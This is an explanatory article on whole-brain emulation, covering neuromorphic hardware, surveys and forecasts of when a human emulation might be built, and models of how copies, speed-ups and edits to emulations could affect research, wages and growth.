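Neuromorphic chips have beaten GPUs mainly on small jobs where data arrives a little at a time. In 2018 Peter Blouw, Chris Eliasmith and colleagues found that the first Loihi chip used about a hundredth of the energy of a GPU to recognise a spoken keyword. They processed one recording at a time, which suits Loihi and leaves most of a GPU idle. A 2021 review by Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel found large gains on some optimisation problems and on networks with feedback, but little or none on the standard feedforward networks that most image recognition used.

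Results on language models are more recent and still modest. In 2025 Steven Abreu, Jason Eshraghian and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2. Early measurements suggested that it ran up to three times as fast as a conventional model of similar size on a small GPU designed for portable devices, and used about half the energy. The leading language models are far larger and run on far more powerful GPUs.

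Intel also reports that Hala Point performs more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt, about five times the rated peak of an H100. Intel tested it on a network with most of its connections removed and random noise as the input, so the figure measures efficiency under favourable conditions rather than performance on a task.

GPUs also remain competitive for large AI services because they can fetch a model's weights once and apply them to many users' requests together, which uses less energy per request. A brain emulation couldn't save energy this way, because each spike affects a different set of synapses, and copies of the emulation would soon have different synaptic states. Neuromorphic hardware is therefore likely to offer more for running emulations than for running today's language models.

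## Expert surveys, forecasts and past predictions

Published dates for the first human brain emulation range from 2028 to thousands of years from now. Nobody can check most of them yet, but the deadlines for some older predictions have passed. Different assumptions explain much of the disagreement among the rest.

### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists in late 2024 (*What are memories made of?*, 2025). They emailed 273 researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory, and 33 replied (12.1%). They also emailed 3,830 people who had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 replied (7.3%). Only 230 of the 312 answered every compulsory question.

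With response rates this low, the people who replied may not be typical. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to answer. But about nine in ten respondents came from COSYNE, where many attendees are brain modelers, and they may be more hopeful about such models than other neuroscientists.

Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. A majority also thought that reading a memory from a static brain would require measuring the types and locations of individual biomolecules, at least in some cases. These answers are compatible because researchers may need molecular labels to measure synaptic strengths.

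Respondents then estimated the chance that an emulation made from a preserved brain could, in theory, reproduce the animal's long-term memories. The median answer was 40% if researchers had a detailed map of that brain but recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if the recordings came from the same animal. The 40% estimate is more relevant to humans, because nobody can record most of a person's neurons before death.

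Opinions were sharply divided on the easier question of whether a preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. The median estimate was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

For the dates, respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. The survey's definition required an emulation to behave indistinguishably from the original by copying its internal causal structure. The median answers were:

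| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median date for a human emulation falls after 2100, but the form offered no year between 2095 and 2125. Respondents had to choose the nearest option, so an answer of 2125 could mean any year from about 2110 to 2137. Linear interpolation between the 10% and 50% dates gives roughly a 30% chance of a human emulation by 2100. The typical respondent was very uncertain, with 125 years between the 10% and 90% dates.

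Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. At least half the respondents were 90% confident that a human brain would be emulated by 2200, yet the median respondent gave only a 62% chance that an emulation could work even in theory, given a full map and recordings of the same animal. Some respondents may have had other methods in mind. Others said in their comments that their answers about memory were "wild speculation".

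### Schons's estimate

Schons is much more optimistic. He expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human emulation would be generic, because its builders would combine data from many brains.

Both dates depend on first building an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or larval zebrafish. Schons thinks this could take three to eight years and about $100 million. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which puts his latest date for a human emulation in the late 2090s.

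Schons bases the estimate on trends and dozens of conversations with experts. Its weakest part is the step from small animals to mammals. He expects recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain infeasible over the same period, so modellers would have to infer activity from structure and molecules, which he calls speculative. His budget also depends on prices falling, since he estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion with today's equipment.

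Even the mouse date may be too early. The McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect to need another 10 to 15 years just to map a mouse's brain, so the mapping would last through most or all of the 2030s.

The Allen Institute also wrote in a May 2026 article that human emulation is probably "a few decades away", and gave the same three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish. The article describes the report that Schons led and quotes Arkhipov, one of the report's co-authors, so this is not an independent forecast.

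### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

A Monte Carlo model draws uncertain inputs at random many times and counts the results. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, ran 100,000 scenarios, each of which drew:

- a level of detail, centred on detailed electrophysiology (level 5), which sets the computing power required;
- a budget of $1 million to $1 billion for the computer;
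- a curve for future computing power per dollar, fitted to past data and eventually levelling off;
- a year in the next three decades when serious work on scanning begins;
- the time that scanning then takes, about ten years on average;
- the time researchers need to learn how to turn a scan into a working model, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

In each scenario, emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is met:

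arrival = the latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience).

Half of the successful scenarios reached emulation by 2064, and the middle half did so between 2053 and 2080. But in 20% of all scenarios, computers never became powerful enough. Including those failures lowers the chance of emulation by 2080 from 75% to 60%, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the early 2070s.

The choice of hardware curve changes the result more than anything else Sandberg reports. With an older dataset, the median date among successful scenarios was 2059, but 51% of scenarios never succeeded. With an exponential curve, which never levels off, the median was 2115.

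Hanson's *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, on Overcoming Bias, criticised an earlier version for assuming that computing costs would stop falling by about 2040. The exponential curve has no such floor, but it gives a later date because it follows the slower long-term trend rather than the faster growth after 2000.

More recent evidence suggests that the model puts too much weight on hardware, which was the last requirement to be met in 56% of its scenarios. Scanning was last in only 8%, partly because the model sets no limit on the scanning budget. Sandberg had no good way to estimate how long the neuroscience would take, and he describes the model as mostly a combination of his own guesses.

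The required level of detail could matter even more. In *Bad Emulation Advance*, a 2009 Overcoming Bias post about IBM's simulated cat cortex, Hanson repeated his guess that emulations would transform the world "within a century or so". A commenter who called the 2008 roadmap his own, evidently Sandberg, replied that he expected compartment models to be enough. If emulation needed molecular modelling, he wrote, it would arrive "late this century (if ever)".

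Molecular modelling means simulating the molecules while the emulation runs. Measuring molecules once, during the scan, to set the strength of each synapse would require far less computing. So the survey respondents who wanted biomolecules measured were not necessarily predicting that emulation would need molecular modelling, the case that worried Sandberg.

### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from volunteers. In October 2025, the median prediction of the 173 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073. The range, shown on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), was January 2042 to 2207.

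Forecasts for emulating the worm *C. elegans* depend heavily on how the question is worded. A list of related questions on Metaculus' *Will a exascale volume of connectome be mapped and revealed* (2021) gives a 33% chance that someone will upload the worm before 2030 to the satisfaction of leading computational neuroscientists, but a median of 2063 for a digital worm that reproduces the animal's full range of behaviour with at least 90% accuracy. Only ten people had answered the second question, too few to conclude that forecasters expect a human emulation just ten years after a worm.

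In August 2025, traders on Manifold's play-money market *Human whole brain emulation before 2100?* gave "yes" an 80% chance. The market resolves "yes" only if more than 75% of philosophers of mind agree that an uploaded person has kept their identity, which should make "yes" less likely than a working emulation. But the market had few traders, and someone who thinks 80% is too high may have to wait until 2100 to profit from betting against it.

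### Miller's case

Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, argued in *The New York Times* in 2015 that uploading a mind is possible in principle but extremely distant. BioEdge's *Mind the gap* quotes his guess that mapping the connectome of a whole human brain would take centuries. He thought uploading might take thousands or even millions of years.

One of his reasons was that researchers had mapped so little. According to Electronic Design's *Neuroscientist considers problem of uploading the human brain*, he cited a reconstruction of about 1,700 synapses. Ten years later, software had found 523 million synapses in the MICrONS sample of mouse cortex, about 300,000 times as many. A human brain has about 325,000 times as many synapses as that sample.

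The comparison overstates recent progress, because people have checked only a small part of the mouse sample. Another increase of that size would require thousands of microscopes. Even so, this much progress in one decade suggests that "centuries" is too pessimistic an estimate for mapping the wiring. Richard Jones, another sceptic, suggested in The Conversation's *Could we upload a brain to a computer* that mapping the connections of a dead brain might be possible in a few decades.

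Miller's biological argument is stronger. In a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Will you ever be able to upload your brain?* (2015), he points out that axons vary in speed and reliability, that a dendrite's response depends on its molecules as well as its shape, and that all these parts keep changing as the brain learns. Faster microscopes alone would not solve these problems. But the experiments on cell types and synapse size suggest that modellers could infer some of this variation, so the argument doesn't support a delay of thousands of years.

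The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think* emphasises that Miller agrees emulation is possible, and calls for a "moon shot project" lasting decades. The foundation's estimate therefore depends on a level of funding that Miller did not assume.

### Allen's complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045 (AI Impacts, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*). They said faster hardware would not be enough, because someone must also obtain the right software by understanding the brain, copying it or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely by 2045.

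They expected slow progress mainly because of what they called the "complexity brake". In the passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that the brain gets harder to understand as researchers learn more, because the more closely researchers look, the more variation they find.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. This is only partly right, because an emulation's builders would still need to know how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and the complexity brake could slow that work.

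The size of this effect depends on whether the variation is limited. Seung argues in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published in Scientific American, that neurons of one type generally behave alike, so researchers could model each type once and reuse the model throughout the brain. In the worm, about 300 neurons belong to about 100 types, so nearly every pair of neurons needs its own model. A human brain has far more neurons per type.

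A 2023 atlas by Kimberly Siletti, Sten Linnarsson and colleagues partly supports both sides. It sorted human brain cells into 461 groups and more than 3,000 subgroups. That is more variety than older classifications contained, as Allen and Greaves would have expected, but researchers could still catalogue it. Allen founded the Allen Institute, which produces such catalogues and now describes human emulation as a viable long-term goal.

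### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The best-known failed prediction came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. In 2005 he and IBM began the Blue Brain project to simulate brain tissue on an IBM supercomputer. In 2009 he said of building a human brain that "we can do it in 10 years", as Scientific American reported.

By the 2019 deadline, Blue Brain's main published simulation was a 2015 model of about 0.3 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. A human brain has nearly 2.8 million times as many neurons. A later model reached 4.2 million neurons, and the project ended in December 2024.

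The simulated neurons were realistic for their time. Markram's laboratory had measured many types of cortical neuron and represented each with hundreds of compartments. But nobody had a connectome of the tissue, so the team used a rule that placed synapses where simulated axons and dendrites came close together. Seung notes that researchers had already found real wiring that breaks the simplest version of this rule.

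The European Union chose Markram's larger proposal, the Human Brain Project, as a flagship research programme in 2013. Its most publicised goal was to simulate the whole human brain within a decade. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow scientific scope and its management. Markram lost control of the project the following year, and his successors shifted its focus towards shared data and tools.

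The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, without having simulated a human brain at the level of synapses. It did produce a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online research platform and models of individual patients' brains that surgeons were testing as a guide to epilepsy operations. It also supported neuromorphic computers, including SpiNNaker.

Markram's promise was also too vague to test properly. In November 2009 IBM announced a simulation the size of a cat's cortex, with 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, according to The Register's *IBM lab builds computerized cat brain* (2009). Markram called the simulation a scam because its neurons were too simple. Seung replied that Blue Brain had no clear test of success either. If neuron count were the test, the Fudan team's simulation of 86 billion neurons arguably fulfilled Markram's promise a few years late.

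Blue Brain's record is a good reason to distrust dates from people seeking money for a project. It is weaker evidence that emulation is impossible, because the project never had a scanned brain to emulate. Early hopes of emulating smaller brains have also not been met. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* recounts that OpenWorm grew out of a 2010 New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's brain, which nobody has yet emulated.

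### The 2008 roadmap's dates

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing power to emulate a brain at each level of detail. Their earliest dates were 2019 for a spiking network, at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and 2033 for electrophysiology, at 10²² FLOP/s.

The first date passed long before prices fell that far. The El Capitan supercomputer cost about $600 million and reaches 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or nearly $350 million per 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which the roadmap priced at $1 million. About 1,000 H100s, costing roughly $30 million, can reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but only on arithmetic that suits AI better than brain models. The 2033 date now looks unreachable, because $1 million would have to buy more than 3 million times as much computing power as it did with El Capitan.

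Hardware fell far behind the roadmap's schedule, but El Capitan's peak speed already exceeds what an event-driven emulation with five compartments per neuron would need. The missing biological data are still a bigger obstacle than hardware.

### Comparing the assumptions

| Forecast | First human emulation | Level of detail | Funding | Help from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' respondents, 2024 | 2125 (10% by 2075, 90% by 2200) | Whatever indistinguishable behaviour requires | Not specified | Not specified |
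| Schons, 2026 | Late 2040s, with error bars of 20 to 50 more years | Generic brain, including plasticity, modulators and some non-neuronal cells | Tens of billions of dollars, possibly ten times more | Large for some tasks, limited overall |
| Sandberg, 2014 | 2064 if it ever happens (middle half 2053 to 2080) | Usually within one level of electrophysiology | Up to $1 billion for computing, no limit for scanning | Not modelled |
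| Metaculus, 2025 | November 2073 (2042 to 2207) | Full emulation | Left to forecasters | Left to forecasters |
| Miller, 2015 | Centuries for the wiring alone, far longer for uploading | A particular person's brain, including molecular differences | No special programme | Not considered |

Some of these forecasts are about different things. Miller wrote about uploading a particular person, while Schons expects only the emulation of a generic brain, which is easier. The survey's definition is also stricter than a generic emulation would have to meet, since it requires behaviour indistinguishable from the original brain's. These differences alone could explain why the forecasts are decades apart.

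The forecasts also differ in their assumptions about funding. Schons's dates describe what a well-funded programme might achieve, and he says only a few hundred researchers now work on the problem. Without tens of billions of dollars from governments and companies, there might be no human emulation by the late 2040s, even if he is right about the science.

A forecast can also predict too early a date because it leaves out a necessary technology. *Will We Hit a Wall?* (Alstott, 2014) warns that most forecasts cover only a fraction of the technologies required, and that slow progress in any of the others could delay the whole project. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) identifies tiny probes for collecting data from living brains as one of the two greatest uncertainties. Sandberg's model has no separate step for collecting such data.

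AI could bring whole-brain emulation sooner, but forecasters disagree about how much sooner. Schons expects AI to speed up some tasks greatly, but chemistry and physics would still limit how fast technicians could prepare and image tissue. In December 2024, the 49 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* gave a median chance of 1.5%, with a range of 0.1% to 30%. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

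At the other extreme, *Brain uploading by October 2028?* (Clark, 2025) reports a forecast that AI will bring uploading into existence by that month. Besides better software designed by AI, meeting that date would require laboratories to scan a brain more than a million times larger than the biggest mammalian samples they have traced, and to learn how to turn the scan into a working emulation, all within two years.

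## Models of what running emulations would do

Some writers expect a working human emulation to set off an intelligence explosion because its owners could run it faster than a living brain, run many copies at once, or edit it to think better.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes a similar distinction. In his terms, a fast enough emulation would be a speed superintelligence, a large enough organisation of copies a collective one, and a sufficiently improved emulation a quality one. Nobody can test these ideas on an emulation yet, so the evidence consists of arguments, economic models and comparisons with human researchers.

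### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, breaks the case for an intelligence explosion into three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

By "soon" he means within decades, and he makes exceptions for disasters and for people deciding to stop.

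Emulation supports the first premise. If the brain is a machine and researchers learn to emulate it, the result will be AI in Chalmers's sense. But the second premise needs a method that developers can extend, and he isn't sure emulation is one. Beyond a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it more like the original person. He compares emulation with having children, which also produces human-level intelligence without offering an obvious way to increase it. He still expects emulations to help, because fast or numerous ones could search for a method that developers can extend.

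The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation designed a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, with gains of 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%.

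### Running faster

In what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, minds get faster without necessarily getting smarter. He quotes a 1996 version by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which assumes that designers need two years of their own time to double the speed of computers. If the designers run on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the next six months. All the doublings together take

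2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

after which speed would be infinite. Physics forbids that, as Chalmers says, but he thinks speed might still rise far beyond the human level.

The sum leaves out every step that doesn't speed up with the designers. Making an advanced chip takes about three months, however fast the designers think. If waiting for new chips added three months to each doubling, ten doublings would take 6.5 years instead of 4, and later ones would take about three months each. If building a new factory added two years to each doubling, ten would take 24 years. Speed would then double about every two years, roughly the rate Chalmers's example assumes without emulations.

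The first emulations may not be fast. With 20,000 H100s, each chip would have to update 4.3 million neurons at every 0.1-millisecond step. For five-compartment neurons, each update would take about 22 microseconds, so arithmetic alone would limit the emulation to about 4.5 times real time. Memory bandwidth is a tighter limit. If neurons fired once a second, the same chips could run the emulation at 0.6 to 1.7 times real time. If they fired three times a second, it would run at about half of real time at best.

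Adding chips would speed up an emulation until communication between the chips took too long. At 1,000 times real time, a spike that takes a millisecond to reach the next neuron in a brain would have to cross the computer in a microsecond. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 metres in that time, and switches reduce the distance further by adding delay. A speed-up of 1,000 therefore doesn't break any physical law, but it would need a compact machine designed for the purpose.

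Salamon (2011), writing for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that such hardware might already exist when the first human-level software appears, if the software takes longer to develop than the hardware. In a later talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, she points out that a project four years ahead of its rivals would have 4,000 years of thinking time if its emulations ran 1,000 times faster than people.

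### Waiting for experiments

Those 4,000 years would not include 4,000 years of laboratory work. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of research, each with two months of thinking followed by a three-month experiment. People would finish it in 50 months. Emulations running 100 times faster would do the thinking for each round in about 15 hours, but the experiments would still take 30 months. Emulations running a million times faster than people would save less than another week.

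Copies working in additional laboratories could also shorten the project by testing more ideas in each round. If that reduced ten rounds to five, the project would take 15 months. But the copies couldn't make any individual experiment faster. Human neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature, and it takes a year to find out whether a change in a living animal's brain affects its memory a year later.

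Sandberg listed experiments and the supply of hardware among the possible limits on an intelligence explosion. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argues that none of the limits on his list is likely to matter much. That is plausible for mathematics and much of programming, where the work happens on computers, but much less plausible for neuroscience and chip manufacturing, both of which a project to build better emulations would need.

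Even work on computers involves waiting. In a 1994 essay, Hanson notes that computers would seem slower to a fast emulation. An emulation that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person would wait nearly three years of its own time for a program that takes a day to run. Training and testing other AI systems would cause the same kind of delay.

### Hanson and Shulman on copies

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) centres its economic argument on copying. Hanson imagines someone offering to copy an emulated contract lawyer. The copy would have all her training but no possessions. She might agree if the copy could earn enough to repay a loan for its hardware and still find life worth living. If even a few emulated lawyers reasoned this way, and nobody stopped them, they would keep making copies until wages fell to the lowest level any of them would accept. A large share of all contract lawyers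 might then be copies of one person.

Copies wouldn't need to grow up or go to school, so their population could grow as fast as factories could build hardware, provided that someone paid for it. Hanson also says growth could be slower because each job takes time to learn and the economy takes time to absorb new workers. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he develops the scenario at length and suggests that an economy of emulations might double every month or so.

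*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes ways to get more work from the same hardware. An employer could save an emulation's state when it was rested and alert, start a copy from that state for a short task, and delete the copy afterwards. If every working hour started from a rested state, an emulation could work all 8,760 hours in a year, nearly five times as many as someone who works 1,800.

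Shulman expects competition to favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of copies whose members accept deletion for the good of the group. He suggests the economy might double every few weeks, so a country that allowed such groups could quickly become much more powerful than one that didn't.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that this method could greatly reduce innovation. If one copy learns chemistry and another learns chip design, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind that knows both. If their employer deletes them after each task, anything they learned but didn't write down is lost. Hanson also thinks property rights and contracts could provide most of the benefits of coordination without copies that are willing to sacrifice themselves.

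### Wages and growth

Hanson's wage argument applies when emulations can do a job as well as people can. If a worker earns more than an emulation costs to run, employers profit by running more emulations, and the extra labour pushes wages down. This continues until the yearly wage w reaches the yearly cost of an emulation:

w = P × (i + d) + e

where

- P is the price of the hardware that one emulation needs;
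- i is the interest rate;
- d is the share of the hardware's value lost each year;
- e is the yearly cost of electricity.

If an emulation needs 20,000 H100s at $30,000 each, P is $600 million. At 5% interest and 25% annual depreciation, the chips cost $180 million a year. They draw about 14 megawatts, which adds $12 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total is $192 million a year, or about $22,000 for each hour the emulation runs.

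At that price, nobody would run an emulation to save on wages. An employer who spends $400,000 a year on an engineer pays about $220 an hour. An emulation would have to become about 100 times cheaper to compete, even if it could work around the clock. Cheaper chips wouldn't be enough, because the electricity alone costs $1,400 an hour.

Once emulations are cheap, growth can speed up because labour no longer runs short. Today, a country that builds factories faster than its workforce grows gets less and less extra output from each one. If it could build workers as well, doubling both would double output. In a simple version of the model, output grows each year by

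g = s × y / (P + k) − d

where y is what one emulation produces in a year, s is the share of output that people invest, and k is the value of the tools and buildings each emulation works with. Here d is the share of all this equipment that wears out each year.

Suppose that an emulation's hardware costs $100,000, its tools and buildings cost $400,000, and it produces $200,000 a year. If people invest half of all output and a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, growth is 20% − 10% = 10% a year. Investing all output would raise growth to 30%. If computers were free, each emulation would still need $400,000 of other equipment.

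For the economy to double every month, as in *The Age of Em*, equipment would have to produce output equal to its own value in about six weeks. Emulations might eventually design factories that productive, but copying workers would not by itself provide such factories.

Hanson's own models predict growth between these extremes. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first complement human workers, and wages rise. As machines take over more jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices. With his conservative numbers, growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing improves, which he put at about 40%. An earlier announcement, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998), applies the analysis to both emulations and other AI. Growth at that rate would transform the world, but the economy would still take about two years to double.

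The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion about growth but are less certain about wages. They find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, but automating only research might not. Wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are. In an earlier version, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, they also say that land or energy could eventually stop the acceleration.

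Fully automating production would also take robots. Emulations without good robot bodies could replace programmers and lawyers but not builders or miners, so the supply of human workers would still limit growth.

Early emulations might contribute more by earning money than by trying to improve themselves. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* argues that an AI without expertise in hardware would do better to sell the work it is good at and use the money to buy better hardware. On this view, progress would come from the whole economy rather than from one machine in a laboratory.

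### The number of emulations

The world might have computing power equal to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, according to the compute projection published with the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. That would be enough to run 5,000 emulations in real time if each needed 20,000 chips. The table shows how the number changes as emulations need fewer chips. The last column compares emulations working around the clock with people who work 1,800 hours a year.

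| Fall in cost | H100s per emulation | Emulations on 100 million H100s | Cost per hour | Equivalent human workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 5,000 | $22,000 | 24,000 |
| Tenfold | 2,000 | 50,000 | $2,200 | 240,000 |
| Hundredfold | 200 | 500,000 | $220 | 2.4 million |
| Thousandfold | 20 | 5 million | $22 | 24 million |

The top row is optimistic because storing every synapse in one emulation could take 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, which would leave room for only 1,000 to 2,500 emulations. It also assumes that the owners of all these chips would use them only for emulations, and not for ordinary AI. With 1% of the chips, at most 50 emulations could run.

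UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018. The emulations in the first row would increase that number by about 0.3%, or by about 27% if the cost fell a hundredfold. These percentages understate the effect in a small field, because every emulation could be a copy of one of the field's best researchers. A few thousand such copies could outnumber the human experts in some parts of chip design or neuroscience.

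### Hardware that is waiting

The number of emulations at the start depends on which technology arrives last. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines the claim that cheap hardware will soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg summarised the argument in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about a talk he gave with Shulman.

If hardware is the last obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its developers can afford. They won't be able to run many copies, and growth will depend on how fast factories make chips. If software is the last obstacle, hardware will have kept improving while researchers worked on it. Developers could then run many copies of the first successful program, or run it very fast, almost immediately. Sandberg calls this spare capacity a hardware overhang. He concludes that an early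 explosion would begin gradually and a late one abruptly, and that a late, gradual one is hard to argue for.

Sandberg says the same applies to emulations. If they become ten times cheaper to run each decade, but researchers need two more decades to work out the neuroscience, a chip budget that would run 5,000 emulations now would run 500,000 by the time the first one works. This is a serious possibility, because missing biological data already look like a bigger obstacle than computing power. Hanson similarly warned in 1994 that delaying emulation could make the transition more sudden.

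An overhang would affect only the initial growth in the number of emulations. Once they filled the available chips, their number could grow only as fast as factories built more chips or programmers made emulation more efficient. Projections that the world's stock of chips will grow from 18 million to 100 million H100 equivalents in two years imply a doubling about every ten months, which is very fast but much slower than a doubling every few weeks.

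### Copies as researchers

Thousands of copies of a good scientist wouldn't do thousands of times as much science, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Sandberg writes that, for this reason, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten. For research that has to proceed in sequence, running emulations faster would therefore help more than running more of them. At ten times human speed, 1,000 emulations would do ten years of work in one year, apart from the time they spent waiting for experiments.

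Copies would also share blind spots. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of error 30% of the time. Ten such reviewers who erred independently would all miss it about six times in a million, but ten copies of that reviewer might all miss it nearly 30% of the time. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that copies might do worse in work that depends on creativity, although he thought standardised workers could be an advantage in fields such as contract law.

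Owners of emulations could make copies more varied by training them in different fields, or could emulate many different people once scanning became cheaper. Hanson expects a member of a million-copy family to try hard to be different from the rest. Ordinary research groups also share training and assumptions yet make discoveries, so shared blind spots reduce the value of each extra copy without eliminating it.

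An inability to learn would be a more serious limit. An emulation with fixed synapses could do the short tasks that Shulman describes, but not a long research project. Written notes would help only a little, since each new copy would have to read them before starting and couldn't gain expertise from them. An intelligence explosion driven by emulated researchers therefore needs emulations with working plasticity.

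### Editing the emulation

Editing is the hardest of the three mechanisms and the only one that could make an individual emulation more intelligent than the person it came from. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that builders can copy a brain without knowing how it produces intelligence. Builders who succeeded might therefore still have no idea what to change.

Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that changing one part can break another. The compensating ion channels in the crab's stomach circuit support the comparison, since changing one without the others can stop a neuron working properly. Evidence from drugs is also discouraging. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues reviewed trials of stimulants in healthy adults and found improvements of about a fifth of a standard deviation or less. Software allows many changes that drugs can't make, such as adding neurons,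 but nobody knows which of them would help.

Shulman and Salamon reply that editors could proceed by trial and error, as evolution did. Shulman suggests giving thousands or millions of copies different training, or altering their software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would probably cause impairment or mental illness, he writes, but researchers could keep the few that helped and start the next round from the best copies.

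The results would depend heavily on how well researchers could measure performance. If they tested 1,000 altered copies whose true productivity varied with a standard deviation of 2%, the best would be about 6.5% better than average, and ten equally successful rounds would raise productivity by nearly 90%. But if luck and measurement error added a standard deviation of 10% to the test results, the copy with the highest score would be expected to be only about 1.3% better than average, and ten rounds would raise productivity by about 13%.

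Longer tests would reduce the error but take more time and hardware. At 20,000 H100s each, 1,000 copies would occupy 20 million chips, a fifth of the 100 million in the example. If the copies ran in real time, ten rounds of one-week tests would take ten weeks, but ten rounds that each tested a year of original research would take ten years. Short tests might also select for skill at taking tests. The method would work best for skills that researchers can measure quickly, such as programming speed, and worst for scientific judgement.

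### Conditions for an explosion

More copies and greater speed produce more research, but an explosion also requires that research to keep paying off. Bostrom describes the rate of improvement as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

where optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Doubling the number of researchers achieves nothing extra if each further improvement also becomes twice as hard.

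Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* expresses a similar condition with a parameter r. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is lower if improvements become harder to find or if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Emulations would create a feedback loop because doubling the software's efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many researchers. If r were 2, each doubling of efficiency would take about 71% as long as the one before. If r were 1, every doubling would take the same time, and if it were 0.5, each would take twice as long as the last. Even with r above 1, progress would slow as the software approached the limits of efficiency.

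Nobody has measured r for research on emulations. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion have too little support. Computer chips give a reason for caution, because improving them has become harder. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the historical rate of progress in chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Companies sustained that progress by adding researchers, and cheap emulations could supply far more of them, so this history doesn't rule out an explosion.

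For emulations to start an explosion, several conditions would have to hold together:

- They can learn well enough to do research for months or years.
- They become at least 100 times cheaper to run than the 20,000-chip estimate implies, or someone pays for them despite the cost.
- Enough chips are available, and their owners choose to run emulations on them.
- Experiments and factory construction don't cause most of the delay.
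- Research improves emulations, or finds another kind of AI that people can improve, faster than further improvements become harder to find.

Copying an emulation depends less on new science than speeding it up or making it more intelligent. Once one emulation can learn and work, making another requires only copying a file and having enough hardware to run it. Running it much faster requires new computers, which engineers can work on without understanding the brain any better. Editing it for higher intelligence requires either a theory of how the brain thinks or a very large programme of trial and error. The first effect of a working emulation would therefore most likely be a larger supply of human-level workers, who could speed up research for years without becoming more intelligent than people.

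## Whether brain-like AI or ordinary AI would come first

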